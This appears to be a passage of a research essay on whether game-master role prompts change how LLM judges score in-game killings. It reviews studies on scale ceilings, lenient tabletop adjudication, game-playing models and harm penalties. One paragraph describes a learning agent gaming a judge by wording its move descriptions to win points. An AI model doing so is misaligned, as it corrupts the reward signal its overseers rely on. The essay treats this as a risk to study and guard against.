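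When Saim and Jiang repeated their test of emotions on conduct that most people judge alike, ratings shifted about as much as they had for contested conduct. Positive emotions raised Llama-3.1-8B's ratings by 1.18 points for uncontested conduct and 0.92 for contested conduct. They raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 0.97 and 1.21 points, respectively. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash barely changed for either kind of conduct.

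Part of the conflict comes from the word "contestable", which covers several things. People can agree completely about a trivial matter, so the settled conduct in the emotion study was not necessarily grave. Grave acts can also be hotly disputed, and the ambiguous cases used by Shaw and colleagues, whose ratings changed more, include a relative's request for assisted suicide. Ratings seem to change least for killing described without any circumstances, which real judges rarely have to score.

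In the profession study, the user's profession affected ratings of grave acts as well as minor ones. It accounted for 44% of the variance in Gemini's ratings of disabling someone and 45% in GPT-4.1-mini's, compared with 17% and 21% for restricting someone's freedom. For killing, it accounted for 11% of the variance in Gemini's ratings and 37% in GPT-4.1-mini's, when chance alone would produce about 3%. These shares don't measure how many points the ratings shifted.

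None of these experiments gave a judge a role and then had it rate both grave and minor wrongs. The profession was the user's, the emotion was the narrator's, and the quarrels involved no grave wrongs. The rule is therefore a reasonable guess about role prompts, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### Conviction or the end of the scale

A rating of killing that stays at 99.5 could mean that the model holds firm, or only that the scale has run out. Suppose a model reports

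$$\text{rating} = \min(100,\; w + r)$$

where $w$ is how wrong it judges an act to be before the scale cuts it off, and $r$ is the push from a role. Let $w$ be 70 for breaking the law and 140 for killing. A permissive role with $r = -30$ lowers the rating of law-breaking to 40. Killing drops from 140 to 110, and the model still reports 100. The role has moved both judgments by exactly the same amount, but the experimenter sees only one of them move.

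Probabilities have a similar limit. Reducing the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.41 lowers a probability of 50% to 40%, but lowers one of 99% only to 98.5%. GPT-4.1's probability in the clear cases started at 100.00%, after rounding, so an influence of ordinary size would barely have changed it. The small average shift, which was not statistically significant after unpleasant stories, is therefore poor evidence that the model is harder to influence in clear cases than in ambiguous ones.

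Some of the emotion results seem to reflect the limits of the rating scale. Saim and Jiang also had models rate 1,008 claims to deserve something, half reasonable and half unreasonable. Positive emotions raised ratings of the unreasonable claims more than those of the reasonable ones, which were already high. Negative emotions lowered ratings of the reasonable claims more than those of the unreasonable ones, which had less room to fall.

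One way to reduce the problem is to count only the answers that can still change in the direction being measured. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) excludes participants who began at maximum confidence when it measures how often participants became more confident in a judgment. In this analysis, the severity of a dilemma's consequences had little association with how often participants strengthened or weakened their judgments. The paper calls for testing this with more dilemmas. Its dilemmas come from everyday life, so its results provide little evidence about judgments of murder.

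The ceiling objection has a weakness, though, because a ceiling doesn't stop a rating from falling. A role that made a model indifferent to killing could lower the rating from 99.5 to 50, but none of the 20 professions came close to doing so. This fits the objection only if the model's underlying judgment lies far beyond the end of the scale, like the 140 in the example, and one could fairly call that distance conviction. It remains unclear whether a role shifts the judgment of killing as much as it shifts judgments of other acts, with a larger shift needed before the rating drops much, or hardly shifts it at all.

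Roles may move ratings of killings less than ratings of thefts and lies because killings are already rated near the end of the scale. An experimenter could test this with killings that a baseline judge rates at about 60, perhaps because they were accidental or in self-defence, and with thefts and lies that it also rates at about 60. If a role moved ratings of the thefts and lies by 20 points and of the killings by 2, the end of the scale couldn't explain the difference. If it moved them all by 20, the scale would largely explain why ratings of killing had seemed firm.

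The problem is smaller for a judge that scores progress in a game. In the guard example, the baseline judge gives the killing 5 out of 10, so the score would change if a role raised or lowered the moral deduction by a point or more.

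## Game-master roles and the scoring of in-game acts

A designer who tells a judge "You are a game master", hoping that it will score the killing of the guard by the game's aims, relies on four premises:

1. The model knows what a game master does.
2. The role lowers the judge's moral weight for acts inside the game, and doesn't just make the judge more generous about every move.
3. The judge still tells strong moves from weak ones.
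4. The role itself has this effect, so the designer couldn't get it by stating that the events are fictional or by telling the judge to score only progress.

No published experiment seems to test the whole argument. A full test would have judges score killings and thefts with and without the game-master role, and with and without a statement that the events take place in a game. Existing studies cover parts of the argument, and in several, models played a game instead of judging one.

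### What models know about running a game

*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing game masters as judges. Call of Cthulhu is a tabletop game of horror and investigation whose game master is called the Keeper. The Keeper should call for a dice roll when a player attempts something risky and let routine actions succeed without one.

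The team's test set, CoC-Seduce, covers 16 skills, such as climbing, first aid and firing a handgun. Three models wrote the scenarios, and experienced players of the game checked them. Each scenario states the facts and comes with four versions of what the player says. One version is plain ("I try to climb the wall"). In the others, the player claims expertise, leaves out the risk, or gives a specious reason, for example that the bricks have rough edges. Twenty-two models ruled on the resulting 5,376 statements under the same system prompt. The prompt opens with "You are an expert Keeper" and then instructs the model to call for a roll if and only if the facts imply meaningful risk or difficulty.

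The average model waived 9.26% of the required rolls, or about 427 out of 4,608. It demanded a needless roll in 0.08% of the other cases, or less than one in 768. The table shows the percentage of required rolls that some of the judges waived.

| Judge | Plain statement | Claimed expertise | Risk left out | Specious reason | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.69 | 5.64 | 2.00 | 3.04 | 2.84 |
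| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3.30 | 9.42 | 3.61 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.12 | 4.34 | 8.33 | 12.50 | 7.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.69 | 5.21 | 6.08 | 19.53 | 8.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.33 | 19.01 | 14.32 | 43.14 | 21.20 |
| Average of 22 | 3.63 | 9.58 | 6.78 | 17.05 | 9.26 |

The models waived few of the required rolls when the player spoke plainly, so they can do this part of a Keeper's job. It is unclear whether the title contributed to this, because the prompt also told them when to call for a roll and the study has no judge without the role. The study also tests how the models apply rules, not how they judge morals, since firing a handgun in a dangerous situation calls for a roll whether or not the shot would be murder.

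The judges refused only 43 items, compared with roughly 118,000 rulings. All the refusals came from Claude models, 30 of them from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most concerned the Medicine skill, and few concerned brawling or shooting. Though rare, the refusals show that the Keeper role didn't completely remove real-world caution. A role also can't change a content filter that sits outside the model. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025), a study of a game-master system for solo players, reports that the provider's filters restricted what players could do and interrupted the game. It suggests running a private model instead.

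Knowing a game master's job may not be enough for a model to score progress well, because the job doesn't usually include scoring. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements for a model in this role: inventing original stories, keeping them coherent, adapting to the players' choices and enforcing the rules. A judge that draws on the storytelling side of the role might give a clumsy murder a high score because it makes a good scene.

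Their system, also called CriticaLLM, divides the work between two models. One narrates a simplified version of Dungeons & Dragons. The other, the judge, accepts or rejects each action that a player types after answering questions about whether it fits the rules, the story and the current situation. The judge doesn't check whether actions are moral, which would be hard to do in a game that ends with a fight to the death. Nine experienced players tried the system. The judge rejected at least one action from each of them, and six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate. The survey is small and the models are old (such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini). But this judge gets its standard from specific questions, and the narrator is the model called the game master.

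### Whether a game makes killing count for less

Indirect evidence from models that play games doesn't favour the idea that a fictional setting makes them indifferent to killing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ABHBench*, had 12 models play six chapters of *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids in conflict with their human owners. In one chapter, the player can shoot another android in exchange for information that would help protect people. The team also wrote a short text-only version of this choice. The table shows how often, in per cent, some of the models chose to shoot.

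| Model | Text only | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 87.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 77.1 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 58.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 57.6 | 39.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Nine of the 12 models shot significantly less often in the game than in the text version, and the other three did not change significantly. Ten models never shot in the game. Adding the game's dialogue to the text version lowered o3's shooting rate from 87.3% to 64.2%, adding its images lowered it to 40.2%, and adding both lowered it to 17.5%. Smaller models reacted less consistently, and Mistral Small 3.1 shot more often with both additions than with neither. Replacing the characters' names had no consistent effect, so the models were probably not just repeating what they had read about the game.

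A richer game therefore made most of these models more reluctant to kill, the opposite of what the dungeon's designer wants. But this scene is meant to test the player's empathy for the android, and a dungeon in which guards are obstacles might have a different effect. Knowing only that a scene is part of a game is probably not enough to predict how a model will treat a killing.

The models were also choosing an action, not scoring one, and a model's choice can differ from its judgment. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) wrote two versions of each scenario, one with the model as the person who has to act and one about that person. In one scenario, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that an honest entry was right, but when it had to act, it entered something else in 20 of 32 runs. Li and colleagues rewrote their own prompts in the third person and found significant changes in 13 of 35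 comparisons, though the direction differed between models. A designer therefore can't infer how a model would score the killing as a judge from what it does as a player.

A reply in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) shows that a model can recognise a game and still object to the violence in it. A user asked how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game and win the round. The model suggested tactics such as cutting off the city's supplies, then warned that using a game to represent the destruction of real-world cities could be problematic, although the user hadn't mentioned a real city. A judge that did the same would credit the strategy and then take points off. A single reply doesn't show how common this behaviour is.

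*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on the internal activity of a single small model. It conjectures that a prompt's vocabulary selects the frame for the answer, such as medical, legal or sporting, while concrete harm triggers activity related to ethics. If that is right, words like "dungeon" and "quest" could lead a judge to use a game frame, but stabbing the guard in the back could still lead it to consider ethics when scoring.

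Choosing a more ruthless role may not help. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) had models play characters ranging from moral paragons to villains. The less moral the character was, the less faithfully the models played it, and models with strong safety training did particularly badly. The game-master role may avoid this problem because a game master isn't a villain, but a designer who replaced it with "a merciless dungeon lord" would be more likely to run into it.

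Even if a game-master role did raise the score for the killing, general leniency could be the reason. Nearly all the mistakes in the Call of Cthulhu study favoured the player, and Chen, Shen and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards leniency. The 9.26% and 0.08% are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the actions that needed no roll were routine and carried no risk, which gave the judges very little opportunity to be too strict. A set of borderline actions would be a fairer test. Since every judge was a Keeper, the study also can't show whether the role contributed to the leniency.

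### Telling a useful killing from a pointless one

A role could remove the moral deduction but also stop the judge from distinguishing useful acts from useless ones. Suppose the agent can also kill a sleeping merchant who has nothing it needs, and this move has quality 2 and harm 8. The guard formula adds a constant for strictness, $a$, which was 1 for the judge with a moral weight of 0.1. That judge gives the guard's killing 1 + 8 − 0.8 = 8.2 and the merchant's 1 + 2 − 0.8 = 2.2. A judge that gave both killings 8 would no longer be scoring progress. It might be treating any violence as good play because violence is common in fantasy games.

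The Call of Cthulhu results cast doubt on the models' discernment, because the facts of each scenario stayed the same while the player's wording changed. A specious reason raised the average share of waived rolls from 3.63% to 17.05%, and GPT-5.4's share from 8.33% to 43.14%. Newer models were not reliably better at resisting such reasons. GPT-5.4 waived more rolls overall than the older GPT-5 (21.20% against 16.73%), although GPT-5.5 waived only 8.38%. The two models with explicit reasoning had no advantage either. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B waived 12.70% of rolls, and the ordinary version waived 9.96%.

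These rates depend heavily on which model wrote the items. The judges ruled wrongly on 17.00% of the items by Gemini 3.5 Flash but only 2.11% of those by GPT-5.4. Part of that gap exists because Gemini's scenarios were harder even when the player spoke plainly. The historical setting mattered much less, with average failure rates ranging from 8.4% in a modern city to 10.4% in ancient China.

A learning agent that writes its own descriptions could exploit this weakness in a judge by learning to mention a convenient gap in the guard's armour instead of finding better moves. Human players found similar openings in CriticaLLM, where six of the nine told Berlaimont and colleagues that the judge's checks were easy or fairly easy to get round. Having the game program describe each move would reduce the risk, because the agent could then improve its score only by choosing a different move.

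A judge's ability to discriminate may also depend on what it has already read. If it scores a whole campaign in one conversation, it reads a long series of killings before the latest one. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave ten models dark stories before a standard set of moral questions. Of the 300 stories, 100 were about homicide, and the rest covered subjects such as deception, privacy violations and the mistreatment of vulnerable people. Accuracy fell by 12% to 31% on average. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, dropped from 60% to 49% after first-person accounts of extreme violence.

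The models erred in different directions. GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 grew more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, while Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3 started to condemn harmless everyday behaviour. Judgments of clear physical harm or dishonesty worsened less than judgments of ambiguous cases. Judgments also worsened more when events were told in the first person than when the same events were told in the third person, which matters for games that address the player as "you".

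The tolerance, which a designer might welcome, came with more wrong answers here. The main comparison was with no story, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from the amount of added text rather than its dark content. Most of the models are small or old. Scoring every move in a new conversation, which keeps a role from fading, would also remove most of the exposure to dark text.

### The role or the fiction

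The words "game master" imply that the events belong to a game, so a change in the score could come from the fiction rather than the role. The four-way test that separates a role's name from its criteria can also separate the role from the fiction. The figures in the table are made up. Each one shows a moral deduction, which is the gap in score between a harmless move and a killing that is an equally strong move in the game.

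| | No statement about fiction | "These events take place in a game" |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| "You are a game master" | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The role cuts the deduction by 2.5 points when the prompt lacks the statement but by only 0.1 points when the prompt includes it, so a designer who uses the statement could leave out the role. If the gaps in the right-hand column were 3.5 and 1.2, the role would remove 2.3 points that the statement leaves in place. Adding "score only progress" as a further condition would show whether the role or the statement is still useful once the criteria are explicit.

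If an item's description mentions hit points and an inventory, a judge given neither the role nor the statement can still tell that the killing happens in a game, so adding either one may seem to make no difference. Some of the items should therefore describe the killing without such clues.

A model can label acts as wrong even when the prompt names the game they occur in. Pan and colleagues (2023) created MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games, and had a language model label harmful actions in the scenes. *Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapts a labelling prompt from MACHIAVELLI for a simulation of a town without enough food. The prompt gives the model no role. It contains the game's title and a summary, a statement that the scenes come from this game, and an instruction to identify "moral wrongdoings" in 13 categories, including killing, stealing, deception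 and spying. Failed attempts and accidents also count. In the paper's example, the model labels eavesdropping on a conversation about food supplies as spying.

According to the summary in this prompt, a character could rob or steal to get food if morality is set aside, but theft is still a wrongdoing under the criteria. So a model can identify a text as being about a game and still apply real-world categories to it when the criteria call for them. A model might follow an instruction to ignore morality just as well, but this is less certain, because judges have often kept applying an ordinary standard when researchers reversed the criterion.

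The description of the act also matters. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They wrote variations that kept the same options but spelled out the benefit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into the decision-maker's family. In most of the 22 models, each kind of variation made the rule-breaking choice about 5 to 15 percentage points more likely.

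Spelling out the benefit moved the models most on average, but it moved the 132 people in a survey least, by 8.3 points, compared with 10.5 for vivid suffering and 12.2 for family. Models that began with a strong preference for following the rules shifted about as much as the others, so a judge that is strict at baseline would not necessarily be hard to influence. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors.

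In the dungeon, a sentence saying that the guard's key will free a group of prisoners could therefore raise the score for the killing even if the prompt assigns no role. Designers are likely to include this kind of background in a game-master prompt. If the baseline prompt lacks it, an experimenter may mistake the background's effect for an effect of the role.

The form of the question may have a larger effect than any of this. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict the same and varied how the story was told and the procedure for getting a verdict. The verdicts of four models were fairly stable when only surface details changed, but a different point of view often altered them, and changes to the procedure altered them most. A judge asked to score progress from 1 to 10 may therefore treat the killing very differently from one asked whether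 the move was acceptable, even if both are game masters.

### What the right score would be

Human players often apply real-world morality in games, although the argument so far has assumed that a good judge of a game ignores it. *Real-Life Morals in Gaming* (University of Waterloo, 2022) describes research by Cayley MacArthur, Katja Rogers and Lennart Nacke on how players of *Detroit: Become Human* used their real-world morals to make decisions in the game.

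Another experiment with the same game, *Kill or Spare*, included something close to a role prompt. Its 101 participants played a character with a moral background, an immoral background, or no such framing. They faced up to 13 moral decisions in about 55 minutes of play, and in general they still preferred to act morally. A model could therefore give the killing a low score because it has an accurate idea of how people play.

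The player's goal may change this. Popular Science's *GameSci* (2012) reports on research in which people's moral values guided their choices less when they just wanted to beat the game. If models resemble people here, an explicit goal such as progress should reduce the weight they give to morality more reliably than a job title would. The article also cites Weaver's argument that shooting games such as *Call of Duty* are different because they offer no real moral choice. The dungeon offers one because the agent can sneak past the guard.

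Most designers would also want a judge to mark down some acts even in a game. Many people accept murder in a video game, since nobody dies, but reject the sexual abuse of a child in one, although no real child suffers either. Philosophers call the problem of justifying this difference the gamer's dilemma. The problem arises only if people have both intuitions. Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues (2024) point out in *An empirical investigation of the Gamer's Dilemma* that nobody had checked this, and designed a survey experiment to do so. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* rejects the difference and argues that virtual murder is wrong too, whether or not such games damage the player's character or behaviour.

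An instruction to score by the game's aims would give full marks to child abuse in a game that rewarded it. A designer who wants full marks for killing a guard presumably doesn't want that, but "You are a game master" doesn't specify the limit, so the model may set a different one. Written exceptions would at least make the limit explicit.

Raters also need a standard for what counts as harm. When three of the ABHBench researchers rated the options in the game, they gave shooting the android a positive score for harmlessness because the information would protect humans. A rater who counted the android as a victim would have given it a negative score.

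*TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark of text adventures, avoids hiding such decisions in a single score by measuring progress and harm separately. Its progress score is the highest percentage of a game's checkpoints that the agent reaches. Its harm score adds up the harmfulness of the agent's actions, which are labelled individually. A program can count the checkpoints, so a judge's morals cannot affect the progress score. But the method needs a game with labelled checkpoints, and the harm total grows with the length of play, so harm totals can be compared only between runs of equal length.

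The two numbers can also go back into one reward, with a weight that the designer chooses. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe an "artificial conscience" that Pan and colleagues used in MACHIAVELLI:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{I}[f_{\text{harmful}}(s,a) > \gamma]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $f_{\text{harmful}}$ is a classifier's estimate of how harmful the action is. If the harm estimate exceeds the threshold $\gamma$, the method subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from $Q(s,a)$. The penalty resembles the moral weight $m$ in the guard formula, but it doesn't grow with the harm. The table gives results from ten of the games. The columns for killing and for all violations are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

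| Agent | Game points | Killing | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.67 | 162 | 162 |
| Trained with the penalty | 27.65 | 102 | 106 |

Training for points alone raised killing and other violations by 62% over random play. Adding the penalty cut violations by about a third and points by only 7%. Mujtaba and colleagues also tested agents that ran on LLaMA 2 7B, a small and now old language model. Adding an ethical statement to the prompt lowered the killing score only from 81 to 77. A designer who uses an explicit penalty can set $\lambda$ to zero to reward progress alone. If a judge instead gives a single score, the designer can't set its moral weight directly and can only estimate it from the scores the judge gives.
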